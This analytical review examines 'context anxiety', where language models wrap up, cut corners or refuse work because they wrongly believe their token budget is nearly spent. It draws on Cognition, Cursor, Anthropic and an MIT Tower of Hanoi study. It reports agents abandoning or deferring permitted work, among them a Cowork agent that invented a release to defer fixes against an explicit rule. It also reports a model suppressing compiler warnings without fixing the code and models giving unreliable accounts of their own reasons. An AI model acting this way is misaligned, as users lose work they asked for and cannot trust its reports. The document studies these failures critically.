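# False urgency about token budgets: why language models stop early or rush when they have room left

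## Token limits and what a model can know about them

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Cognition, 2025) reports that Cognition's coding agent Devin, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut corners or left tasks unfinished when the model estimated that it was nearly out of tokens. This happened even in sessions where plenty remained.

A language model shows false urgency when it writes or acts as if its allowance of text, output or compute were about to run out, although enough remains to finish the task. The common informal name is "context anxiety", which describes the behaviour and does not imply that the model feels anxious. To judge a particular case, one has to know how much room there was, how much work was left, and what the model could have known about either.

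### Tokens, windows and caps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, or roughly four characters by the rule of thumb in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026). Models split text differently, so the number of tokens in a document depends on the model.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Definitions differ on whether output counts. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the window as a limit on input alone, while *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, includes the response. The wider definition suits agents better, since whatever an agent writes in one turn becomes input for the next. By late 2026, Anthropic's newer models had windows of one million tokens and its older ones 200,000. The conversation shares that space with the system prompt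 (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, everything the tools return, and any images. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session in its coding tool Claude Code, the system prompt takes up 4,200 of 200,000 tokens before the user types anything.

A separate and usually much smaller limit applies to each response. The caller sets this limit, often through a parameter named max_tokens, and it can go up to 128,000 on Claude models with a million-token context window. Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and some services let the developer cap the trace with a thinking budget. On Anthropic's service, thinking tokens count toward the same max_tokens as the answer, so long reasoning leaves less room for the answer.

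Operators may also cap what a run costs. A run can reach that cap well before it fills the context window, because each request resends the whole history and the provider bills it again as input. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls while its history grows steadily from nothing to 80,000 tokens. The average call carries 40,000 tokens, so the operator has paid for two million input tokens, while a million-token window is still more than nine tenths empty. Providers discount text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but frees no space in the window. A model in such a run could be right to warn that the cost cap is nearly spent, but it would be wrong to say that the window is nearly full.

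### What happens at a limit

Software enforces all of these limits. A response ends when the model finishes it or when software cuts it off (truncation). *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives the recorded length as $\min(T, C)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens the full response would take and $C$ is the cap. It sorts responses at any given budget into correct, incorrect and unfinished. A truncated response may contain pages of reasoning and no final answer.

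Services handle a full context window differently. Anthropic's returns an error if the input alone exceeds the window. If the input fits but the response reaches the end of the window, models from the Claude 4.5 generation onward stop there, and the service reports the reason. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, and a user may not notice.

Agents mostly encounter these limits through a harness, the software around a model that runs its tools, feeds back the results and manages its context. According to Anthropic, when the service rejects a request because input and max_tokens together exceed the limit, Claude Code retries with a smaller max_tokens. If no smaller value fits, it compacts the context, replacing earlier conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness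 of this kind with a budget of 32,768 tokens. When the context reached three quarters of that budget, the harness kept the system prompt and the task message and replaced everything else with a single message.

A context reset is more drastic, because the harness clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handover covering the state of the work and the next steps. According to Anthropic, the new agent gets a clean slate, but its knowledge of the earlier work is limited to what the handover contains.

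### Why a model has no gauge

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens and produces another. The surrounding software holds the size of the context window, the value of max_tokens and the running cost, and the model has no access to them unless someone writes them into the text. The tokens already used are in the model's input, but that doesn't mean the model has counted them.

Shao and colleagues tested this directly by giving three models the same 50 inputs of varying length and asking how many tokens were in the context. On the longer inputs, the guesses tended to fall on a few recurring values, such as 6,200 or 9,800. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. A guess that is too low makes the remaining room look larger than it is, whereas Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 underestimate its remaining room. So poor counting does not lead to false urgency by itself.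 The effect depends on the direction of the error and on the limit the model subtracts its count from, which it cannot learn by counting.

The amount of work done so far is also a bad proxy for how full the context window is. Anthropic's service removes the thinking of earlier turns from the history on its older models, and compaction removes much more. An agent several hours into a job may have a nearly empty window, with a summary of all that work at the top.

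A model that writes about its remaining room must therefore get the figure from somewhere, and there are four candidates:

- **A countdown**, meaning a message in which software tells the model how many tokens remain. By late 2026 Anthropic supplied a running count of the window to only two of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compared a model without one to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock.
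- **Instructions.** A prompt can state a budget, or explain that the harness compacts and that the end of the window is not the end of the job. Anthropic advised developers who used Sonnet 4.5 in such a harness to include that explanation, because otherwise the model might start to wrap up as it approached the limit.
- **A limit remembered from training.** Text about earlier models contains plenty of window sizes that newer models have outgrown. A model with a million-token window that fell back on a remembered 200,000 would be wrong by a factor of five. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the recurring values in their test also reflect token counts that the models saw in training.
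- **A guess from the length of the text**, with the weaknesses just described.

Of the four sources of information about a token limit, only the countdown is a measurement. Instructions are accurate only if the developer keeps them up to date, and a limit learned in training becomes wrong whenever the context window changes. None of the four shows how long the rest of the task will take.

### Tokens needed and tokens remaining

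Two quantities make the definition precise. Let $N$ be the number of tokens needed to finish the task from the present point, and $R$ the number remaining before some limit ends the work. Write $\hat{N}$ and $\hat{R}$ for the model's estimates of them. A model that stops when $\hat{N} > \hat{R}$ shows false urgency if in fact $N \leq R$. Either estimate can be at fault. (The numbers in the next three cases are invented for illustration.)

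A model can stop early because it underestimates $R$. Suppose an agent has five short test files left to write at about 2,000 tokens each, so $N$ is about 10,000. Its window holds 200,000 tokens and the session has used 60,000, so $R$ is 140,000. The model estimates $N$ correctly but puts $R$ at 5,000, so it writes one file, adds a note about the other four and ends the session.

A model can also misjudge $N$. Suppose a user asks for a table of 100 rows at about 30 tokens each, so $N$ is about 3,000. The prompt states the output limit of 8,000 tokens, so the model has the correct $R$. But it estimates 300 tokens per row, or 30,000 for the table, so it prints ten rows and remarks that the rest follow the same pattern. *Lost in Context*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies such misjudgments of how many tokens a task requires as part of the cause of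 context anxiety.

Suppose instead that the output limit for the same table is 2,000 tokens. Then $N$ exceeds $R$, and the model is right to warn the user and offer the table in two parts.

Real exhaustion is common enough that this last case matters. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports on 200 sessions of agents built on small language models, run without compaction and with a window of 49,000 tokens. In 102 of them, a single turn of reasoning used up all the remaining room. The median prompt at the last successful turn was 17,800 tokens, a little over a third of the window. A warning at that point would have been correct in those sessions, even though the window was mostly empty. A low fill level is a reason to suspect false urgency, but it can't confirm it without some idea of $N$.

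$N$ is hard to determine. When a model stops early, nobody observes how many more tokens the rest would have taken, just as a truncated response shows only that its full length exceeded the cap. An observer of a deployed agent can often read $R$ from the logs, but has to infer $N$ from the nature of the task or run the task again. An experimenter can choose a task whose solution has a known length.

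The value of $R$ also depends on which limit will end the work. In a harness that compacts the context, an agent can keep working after it reaches the end of the window. One session in the *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* tests compacted five times and solved its task after 177 turns. An agent in that position with 5,000 tokens left in its window might have hundreds of thousands left for the task. If it hurries, its urgency is false even though it has correctly judged how much of the window is left.

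Some early stopping is also prudent. The number of tokens needed and the number available are not known exactly in advance. A truncated response may contain no answer, whereas an early stop usually leaves something usable. If the remaining work might take 5,000 to 15,000 tokens and 12,000 remain, it is sensible to save a summary before going on, even if the work turns out to need only 6,000. Early stopping is false urgency only when no reasonable safety margin would explain it, as in the example with 10,000 tokens needed and 140,000 available.

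The comparison of $\hat{N}$ with $\hat{R}$ describes a model's behaviour and doesn't imply that the model computes the comparison internally. A remark about limited space could be a stock phrase that the model learned in training and repeats without estimating anything. A model can also stop short for reasons unrelated to budgets, such as a habit of brief answers, so a premature stop is weak evidence of false urgency unless the model's words or its response to a changed budget also suggests it.

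### The decline in quality on long inputs

Models also perform worse as their input grows, regardless of how accurately they estimate their limits. The standard reference is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Earlier long-input tests often made the task harder as the input grew, so they couldn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Chroma held the task constant and varied only the length. In its main experiments, it hid a sentence in a longer text and asked a question that the sentence answered, using eight input lengths and eleven positions for the sentence.

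Performance fell as inputs got longer in every experiment. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common, and wrong sentences that resembled the right answer lowered performance more in longer inputs. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. The answers are about a sentence long, so the models were never likely to run out of room, and false urgency is a poor explanation of the result.

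Those models are now well behind the frontier. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at one million tokens on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find a particular instance of a request among many similar ones in a long conversation. The figure is Anthropic's own, and a score at one length doesn't show how steeply performance declines with length. Anthropic still warns in its current documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

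Long-input decline depends on the number of tokens actually in the context, while false urgency depends on the limit the model assumes and its estimate of the remaining work. One can distinguish them by changing only the stated budget and leaving the rest of the text alone. Behaviour that changes in response is due to urgency, while errors that persist until someone shortens the input are due to the decline. The two will often occur together in a long agent session, and they may make each other worse, since a model that reads a crowded context less reliably could also misjudge how much work is left. Anthropic's engineers nevertheless list loss of coherence as the window fills and premature wrapping up near a supposed limit as separate problems.

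Two online glossary entries, PromptLayer's *Context anxiety* and Envisioning's *Context Anxiety*, use the term for the decline in quality on long inputs, and PromptLayer concedes that it has no single definition. Below, "context anxiety" means false urgency about context, as Cognition and Anthropic use it, and "long-input decline" means the decline in quality.

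## Reports from deployed agents

The first evidence of false urgency came from developers who ran agents on real work and reported what they noticed. Cognition published its account on 29 September 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its engineers must have worked with the model before the public could.

### What Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5

Cognition called Sonnet 4.5 the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window, meaning that the model worked differently as the window filled. Near the limit, Sonnet 4.5 summarised its progress unprompted and settled on fixes sooner to finish the task. A developer would want roughly that when the limit is near, but the model also did it with plenty of room left, and then it took shortcuts or left work unfinished.

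Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its remaining tokens were consistently too low, but very precise. A model guessing from the length of the text should produce vague or recurring values, as the models in Shao and colleagues' counting test did. A precise figure looks more like arithmetic on a number in the context, such as the running count that Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5. But a correct count should not produce estimates that are always too low. Perhaps the model started from the last count it had seen and subtracted too much for the text added since then. Or perhaps it writes exact-looking numbers whether or not it has any basis for them. Cognition printed no examples, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right or how large the errors were.

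The model also wrote many notes without being told to, in files with names like SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md. It did this more near the end of the context window, and it spent more tokens on summaries when the window was shorter. In some sessions it used more tokens on summaries than on the problem itself. When Cognition tried relying on these notes in place of its own memory system, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, so an agent that stopped early to write a handover could still leave the next agent badly informed.

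Early in a session, Sonnet 4.5 ran several commands or read several files at once, but it became more cautious as its context window filled. Cognition guessed that the model had learned during training how many tokens its tool calls would produce. The parallel calls also used up context faster, so the anxious behavior started sooner.

Prompting helped only when Cognition put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. An instruction at the start of the conversation was not enough to stop the model from wrapping up early.

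Cognition did not publish how often any of this happened, on which tasks, or over how many sessions. It reported that the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast as the old version and scored 12% higher on an internal test of junior developers' work, but those figures compare whole products and can't isolate the effect of fewer premature stops. There was also no control group, only Cognition's remark that it had never noticed these behaviours in earlier generations of models.

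Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts in other circumstances too. In the week the model was released, 0x4d44 described in *Growing code* asking it to clear compiler warnings about unused code. The model told the compiler to allow unused code and left the code as it was. 0x4d44 doesn't connect this shortcut with a filling context window. (The same post uses "context anxiety" for the user's own fear that the window will run out before the task is done.) To show that the assumed limit causes shortcuts, one would have to find more of them when the model assumes the limit is near than when it doesn't.

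### The million-token workaround

Cognition came close to making that comparison while looking for a fix. It enabled the one-million-token window that Anthropic then offered in beta for Sonnet 4.5, but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

This works as a natural experiment because the limit the model assumed changed while the usable limit did not. Under either setting, an agent that has used 150,000 tokens has 50,000 left before the run must end. With the standard window, a correct count of remaining tokens would also be 50,000, and the window would be three quarters full. With the larger window, the count would be 850,000, and the window would be only one fifth full even when the agent reached the 200,000-token cap.

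Both settings also allowed the same amount of text into the context, so any decline in performance on long inputs should have affected both. If the shortcuts did disappear at equal lengths, the limit the model assumed is the better explanation.

Cognition's engineers were trying to make a product work, and they did not assign sessions to the two settings at random. They knew which setting was on when they judged the behaviour normal, and they did not say whether the reminders stayed in the prompt. Anthropic may also have served the beta differently in ways unrelated to the size of the window. None of these seems a likelier explanation than the obvious one, but a small controlled test would have addressed them all. This is still the best causal evidence in the field reports, because Cognition changed a setting and observed what the agent did.

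The workaround makes the model overestimate its remaining budget instead of underestimating it. A model that has used 195,000 tokens has 5,000 left under the cap but would estimate 805,000, so it has no reason to save its work. Cognition could tolerate this error because its own software compacted the context. A developer without such software would risk truncation instead of premature stops.

### Reports on OpenAI's models

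OpenAI's Codex coding models have drawn similar complaints, though the causes are less certain. The clearest case comes from Cursor (2025), which makes a code editor with a built-in agent and adapts its harness to each new model. At one point its prompt told Codex to preserve tokens and not be wasteful. Codex became less likely to attempt ambitious tasks or explore a codebase extensively. Sometimes it stopped with a message that it was not supposed to waste tokens and did not think the task was worth continuing.

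Codex was not near any limit in that case. Cursor had told it not to waste tokens, and it applied that instruction to the task itself. Cursor attributed this to OpenAI's models giving the developer's standing instructions precedence over the user's messages, so that a general remark about waste could override a user's explicit request for a large job. Unlike the model Cognition described, Codex did not claim to be running out of room, but the user is still left with unfinished work. Cursor did not say which version of Codex did this or how often.

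User complaints are harder to interpret. In *GPT-5-Codex is hesitant and stops*, a thread on Cursor's forum, people described a model that announced its next step and then ended its turn, sometimes after a single paragraph and before editing any code. One contributor said all the GPT-5 models did this once the context had filled and the software had summarised it once or twice, and that starting a new chat fixed it. Another said plain GPT-5 had never had the problem.

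The contributor who blamed the summaries may have seen false urgency. But a new chat removes the long input, the lossy summary, and any sign that the session is old, all at the same time. Harness faults can also cause similar behavior. Cursor found that GPT-5-Codex did 30% worse on Cursor's internal benchmark when the harness failed to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and that Codex models without that reasoning often lose track of subgoals. An agent that has lost its plan may stop early without estimating any budget.

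In a later thread, *All automations are stopping early as of today*, a user reported that scheduled jobs running on Codex 5.3 had suddenly begun to stop partway. When the user asked the agent why it had stopped, it either apologized or gave a reason that made no sense. A reply acknowledged a recent problem in which the model stopped after just a few steps, and suggested switching to GPT-5.4. The fault began on a particular day and appeared within a few steps, so it does not look like a response to the context window filling up.

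In an announcement quoted by the software developer Willison, OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max its first model natively trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Such training might teach a model that it can keep working after a window ends. However, the announcement concerns tasks that used to fail at the context limit, not tasks that models abandoned before reaching it.

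### Work deferred to an invented release

Agents also put off work when no token limit is involved. O'Reilly published an account by a developer who used Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product, to plan releases of an open-source bug-finding tool. Cowork also directed a second agent that wrote the code. There was no deadline, and the developer had told Cowork that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, version 1.5.6.

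The agent kept proposing to move some fixes to version 1.5.7, which nobody had planned. In one message it cited the rule accurately and still kept a group of items marked as acceptable to defer. Later, when the developer asked what it meant by "carry-forward", it replied that it had been inventing a future release to put work into. Within a day it deferred 11 of 15 code-review findings, and the next morning it proposed to ship with seven known bugs.

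The developer had Cowork search about six weeks of chat history for such incidents. It found more than a dozen, five of which directly contradicted the rule. Cowork was reporting on its own behaviour, and there is no count of the times it simply did the work.

A nearly full context window isn't an obvious cause, because the coding agent had a separate, fresh context and offered the same kind of deferral. It took instructions from the first agent, though, so it may have picked up the framing there. If a Claude agent will put off work with no apparent budget limit, some premature stops in long sessions may come from a general tendency to wrap things up, with the agent citing "context" because it is a plausible reason. The account doesn't name a model version, so it is unclear whether this was the same tendency that Cognition found in Sonnet 4.5.

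The developer also asked the agent to explain itself. It listed five causes, including a self-imposed pressure to deliver quickly, and conceded that no deadline existed. The developer was right not to take this explanation at face value, even though it sounds like an admission of something close to anxiety. The developer's account cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models' answers to new questions shifted toward A, and their written reasoning defended those answers without mentioning the pattern.

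A model asked about its earlier output can reread the transcript, but it has no record of the computation behind it. So the developer made the agent label each claim as either visible in the transcript or a guess about causes, and trusted only the first kind. The proposed cause still changed. A fresh chat given the whole conversation described the push for speed as part of a wider habit of ending every turn with another action queued up. Then Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher at King's College London, suggested that the model could not leave an item unresolved. All of these explanations fit the transcripts, so rereading them can't establish which is right.

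The same doubt applies to a model's remarks about running low on space. Cognition's workaround avoids this problem because nobody had to ask the model for its reasons.

### Models released in 2026

Anthropic's engineers reported that the behaviour seen in Sonnet 4.5 had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but Anthropic raised it again with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, describes this as "context-budget concern". In very long sessions, the model may suggest a new session, offer to summarise and hand over, or trim its own work. Anthropic calls these cases rare and says they arise most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. It advises developers to hide the countdown where they can and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample room.

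Anthropic's account carries some weight because it describes an unflattering habit in the company's own model. But Anthropic calls the habit "rare" without giving a number. The habit could be rare across all sessions and still be common in very long ones, which Anthropic recommends the model for.

The same guide covers early stopping under a separate heading. Late in a long session, Fable 5 may announce its next action and end the turn without taking it, or ask for permission it already has. Users complained about the same behavior in GPT-5-Codex. Anthropic does not connect this behavior with budgets.

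Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026, and Anthropic's guidance for it partly combines the two subjects. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same unfinished turns and offers a longer version of the earlier prompt to prevent them. One of the added lines is an instruction not to stop because the context or session is long. Anthropic doesn't say that it saw Fable 5.1 stop for that reason. The line may respond to something in its tests, or it may be a precaution left over from the previous model. Its inclusion does suggest that Anthropic still thought the instruction worth including.

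Fable 5.1 can also make the opposite mistake and run out of room. At its two highest effort settings, the model may draft much of a long document in its reasoning trace and then write it out again as the reply, which can make the response hit its max_tokens limit. Anthropic suggests telling the model what the limit is and what happens when a reply reaches it. A model that hurries unnecessarily in one setting may therefore waste tokens in another, where it would be a mistake to tell it that it has plenty of room.

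Anthropic's guidance for newer models still covers the subject. *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists finishing long tasks among the points that need attention in Fable 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts among those for Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither entry mentions budgets, but the omission means little, since the entry for Fable 5 also leaves out the context-budget passage in that model's own guide.

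Cognition's experience seems to have improved. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story from July, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, describes leaving Fable 5 to work overnight and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours. He says earlier models could stay on a task for a few minutes, maybe an hour. That is hard to reconcile with Cognition's statement ten months before, which praised Sonnet 4.5 for faster and more reliable sessions of several hours, and such testimonials are a loose measure of how long any model keeps working. Alberti also complains that earlier models would settle on the first plausible cause of a fault and stop there, which he attributes to training that rewarded giving an answer no matter what. This is another cause of early stopping that doesn't depend on concern about tokens.

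So some current models still do it, at least on the evidence for Fable 5. Whether the newest ones do remains unclear.

### Vending machines and a failing battery

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and physical businesses, has run two experiments that bear indirectly on the question. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was easy, but a full run could exceed 20 million tokens, far more than any context window could hold.

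Every model had runs that failed. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and in others it drifted into long tirades from which it rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the failures and the point at which the context window filled. They concluded that memory limits were not the cause, although people tend to blame a full context when a model fails late in a very long run.

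That result shows that an agent can break down dramatically over a long run for reasons unrelated to its token budget, but it doesn't refute Cognition's report. The models in *Vending-Bench* predated Sonnet 4.5, and the harness discarded old text during the run, so a full window did not end the job. The comparison also used the actual fill of the window, not the fill that the model assumed. The same check is worth making before attributing any late failure to context.

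*Butter-Bench*, which Andon Labs published later in 2025, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands. In one run, the robot's battery was running down and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling it, failed to dock it with its charger. The model responded with pages of increasingly theatrical text about its condition. The episode became well known, but it differs from context anxiety because the battery really was running down, so the urgency was not false. It does show that models can write at length about running out of things other than tokens. One transcript is not enough to tell whether the text affected what the robot did.

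### How often, and why

The field reports show that deployed models sometimes wrap up, cut corners or offer to hand over the work when they have room to continue. They suggest looking for this behavior in long sessions, near a limit that the model treats as real, and where the harness displays a countdown. Cognition and Anthropic agree on much of this, though they wrote for different reasons.

The public accounts above don't show how often agents stop needlessly. People start a forum thread when an agent quits, and hardly anyone starts one when it finishes. Large numbers of sessions make the rate even harder to judge. If a company ran 10,000 sessions a day and one in a thousand ended in a needless stop (the figures are invented), its engineers would see ten cases every day. They could reasonably call the behaviour a pattern, while a typical user might never meet it. All of the accounts are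 compatible with rates that low, and with much higher ones.

The reports that mention token budgets concern only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and most of the detail is about Anthropic's. Its models could be more prone to the behaviour, but it could equally be that Anthropic writes more about such things or that more people run Claude in long agent sessions. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing different models on the same tasks.

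The field reports give even weaker evidence about why agents stop early, though Cognition's workaround is a partial exception. Many things change together during a long session, including the length of the input, the number of summaries, the difficulty of the remaining work and the model's apparent token allowance. An operator could use ordinary logs to record how many tokens were left at each unfinished stop, then resume a random half of those sessions from the same point with only the stated allowance increased. If the agents with the larger allowance finished more often, the assumed budget would be at least part of the cause.

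## A controlled experiment: models that call a solvable puzzle too long

*Lost in Context*, by Ifueko Igbinedion and four colleagues at MIT, compares six models on the same task, which none of the field reports did. The task is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution has a known length, so a reader can check a model's claim that the answer is too long to write out.

### The puzzle and the runs

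The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of $n$ disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other $n-1$ disks must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again to land on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves, then

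$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which works out to $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer while the method stays the same.

Igbinedion and colleagues used puzzles with 2 to 8, 10 and 12 disks, with 30 puzzles at each count. They asked for some reasoning followed by the full list of moves, one per line, in the form "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". They used five sets of peg names to discourage memorised answers. Three pegs allow six combinations of start and destination, which makes 30 across the five sets of names, so the 30 puzzles at each count are probably the same puzzle with the pegs renamed.

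The six models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successor Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1. All date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each model was run on 270 puzzles, for a total of 1,620 runs. Errors in the providers' services spoiled 35 of these, leaving 1,585 for analysis.

Each run had a limit of 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, depending on the model, but the task prompt did not mention it. Any statement that the answer would not fit therefore had to be based on a guess or on something learned in training.

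To find such remarks, the MIT team gave the reasoning traces to other language models acting as judges. It told each judge to count the passages that called the final answer too long, impractical or infeasible to write out, and to ignore passages that only called the puzzle hard. The paper then divides the failures into anxiety-driven ones, in which the model abandons the task and claims that it lacks the resources, and capability-driven ones, in which it makes a real attempt but gets the answer wrong. But the team did not tell the judges to check whether the model actually gave up.

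All six models made some of these remarks, generally more as the number of disks rose. Sonnet 3.7 and R1 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. The table shows the paper's results next to the length of the answers, calculated from the paper's figures for tokens per move.

| Model | Output limit | Tokens needed, 10 disks | Tokens needed, 12 disks | Solved, 10 disks | Solved, 12 disks | Failures classed as anxiety-driven |
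|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 25,575 | 102,375 | 8% | 0% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | 13,299 | 53,235 | 5% | 0% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 13,299 | 53,235 | 7% | 0% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 13,299 | 53,235 | 22% | 4% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 25,575 | 102,375 | 16% | 2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 13,299 | 53,235 | 3% | 0% | 5.1% |

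The last column gives each model's share of failures, and some of these shares are only a few runs. Based on the accuracies in the paper, Sonnet 4.5 failed about 75 of its 270 puzzles, so its 10.7% is about eight runs. Gemini's 5.1% is about five. The shares for Sonnet 3.7 and R1 are about 63 and 65 runs, nearly a quarter of each model's attempts.

### Which answers would have fitted

According to *Lost in Context*, every puzzle stayed well within the models' output limits. Its own figures contradict this. They put one move at about 13 tokens for most of the models and about 25 for Claude, which splits the same line into smaller pieces. Twelve disks on a Claude model therefore need

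$$4{,}095 \times 25 = 102{,}375 \text{ tokens},$$

against a limit of 64,000. A Claude model that called this answer too long was right, before it had spent a single token on reasoning.

R1 and Kimi had less room at twelve disks than the paper suggests. Their answer needed 53,235 of 60,000 tokens, which left fewer than 7,000 for everything else. If the reasoning trace counts toward the limit, as it does on Anthropic's service, a model that reasons at length before answering could easily run out, so it's hard to call a warning about length false in this case.

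At ten disks, however, any remark that the answer would not fit was false. A Claude model needed 25,575 tokens and had more than 38,000 to spare, while R1 needed 13,299 out of 60,000.

The paper's aggregate shares mix these cases, but counting can partly separate them. Each model faced 30 puzzles with twelve disks, so at least 33 of Sonnet 3.7's roughly 63 anxiety-driven failures came from puzzles whose answer fitted comfortably. The same reasoning gives at least 35 for R1 and about nine for Kimi. All of o4-mini's roughly 14 such failures involved false urgency, since even the longest answer used less than half of its limit. Counting can't separate the cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, because all of their few failures of this kind could have come from twelve-disk puzzles.

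If Sonnet 3.7 complained in all 30 of its twelve-disk runs, excluding them lowers its share from 73% to about 59%. That is still a majority, so the main finding for this model holds, assuming the judges labelled the runs correctly.

Whether the twelve-disk remarks were right also depended on an output-limit setting that the model could not know. Anthropic allowed Sonnet 3.7 up to 128,000 output tokens in a beta that developers could switch on, and Google Cloud's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists the same maximum, although the paper describes its limits as the largest that each public service offered. With the beta on, the twelve-disk answer would have fitted with about 25,000 tokens to spare, and the same remark would have been false.

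The 2% accuracy listed for Sonnet 4.5 at twelve disks is hard to believe, because a complete answer should have been impossible at that size. To fit 4,095 moves into 64,000 tokens, the model could have spent at most 15.6 tokens on each move, with no reasoning at all. The figure of 25 tokens per move may be too high. Each move is a line of nine short words, which is about 12 tokens by the usual rule of thumb. If Claude needed only 13 tokens per move, as the other models did, the answer would have fit, though tightly.

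A 2% success rate is impossible with 30 puzzles, since one success would be 3.3%, and fewer usable runs would make that percentage higher. Several other entries, such as 98% and 99%, are also impossible with 30 runs. The table may come from a different set of runs than the one the paper describes. The failure counts above are approximate because they depend on this table.

### How far the judges can be trusted

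To check their judges, Igbinedion and colleagues had six judge models label the same traces, and pairs of judges agreed 77.9% of the time. The same six models had taken the test, so each judge labelled some of its own reasoning. As a second check, three people then labelled 50 randomly chosen traces.

The measure of agreement with the human labels is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If two labellers agree on a fraction $p_o$ of the traces and would agree on a fraction $p_e$ by chance, then

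$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa between the models and the human consensus was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa among the humans was only 0.48, so most of the disagreement may come from the category itself, since it is often unclear whether a sentence expresses worry about length.

Measured against the human consensus, the judges flagged 21.2% of the traces that contained no such worry and missed 20.0% of those that did. At this error rate, a judge would class about a fifth of a model's failures as anxiety-driven even if the model never wrote a worried remark. The shares for o4-mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini are all below that, so judging errors could account for everything the paper reports about those three, including the o4-mini cases that the counting argument would otherwise establish.

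The shares for Sonnet 3.7, R1 and Kimi are too high for that explanation. Errors in both directions pull high shares down as well as low shares up. Correcting for the two error rates raises Sonnet 3.7's 73% to about 89%, but it lowers Sonnet 4.5's 11% to below zero, which is impossible. The error rates must therefore differ between models, and 50 traces are too few to show by how much.

Even if the judges agreed perfectly, their labels could mix two different reasons for calling an answer too long. Their instructions treat "the answer will be too long to write out" as equivalent to "would exceed output limits", which is a claim about a budget. But the first phrase could just as well reflect a view about what readers want, since hardly anyone would enjoy 1,023 lines of disk moves. A chat model may have learned to abbreviate long lists because readers prefer it, and that habit would look the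 same to the judges. To separate the two, one could state the true limit in half of the prompts and see whether the remarks become rarer. The MIT team never changed what the models were told about their limits.

### Accuracy and the length of answers

Runs with worried remarks were less often correct, but they were also concentrated on harder puzzles and on particular models. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore estimated the difference with a fixed-effects regression, a method that removes the average effect of each model and each disk count before comparing runs:

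$$Y_{idm} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_{idm} + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon_{idm}.$$

Here $Y_{idm}$ is 1 if model $m$ solved puzzle $i$ with $d$ disks and 0 if it did not, and $C_{idm}$ indicates whether the judges found a worried remark. The term $\mu_m$ accounts for the model's general ability, and $\gamma_d$ for the difficulty of that number of disks. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the remaining difference associated with the remark, estimated at −0.153 with a standard error of 0.026. The paper calls this 15.3%, but it means 15.3 percentage points, for example from 60% correct to about 45%.

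A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that worry about length caused the failures. Part of the association follows from the task itself, because a model that writes that it won't list all the moves, and then doesn't, has failed. Causation could also run the other way. A model may first lose track of the disks and then write that the solution is getting too long as a way to stop.

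The controls are also crude, because they assume that one model's advantage over another is the same at every disk count. Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini both solve all the three-disk puzzles, but at eight disks they solve 41% and 22%, respectively. A single number per model can't represent a gap that changes with disk count, and the resulting error could bias $\beta_1$ up or down.

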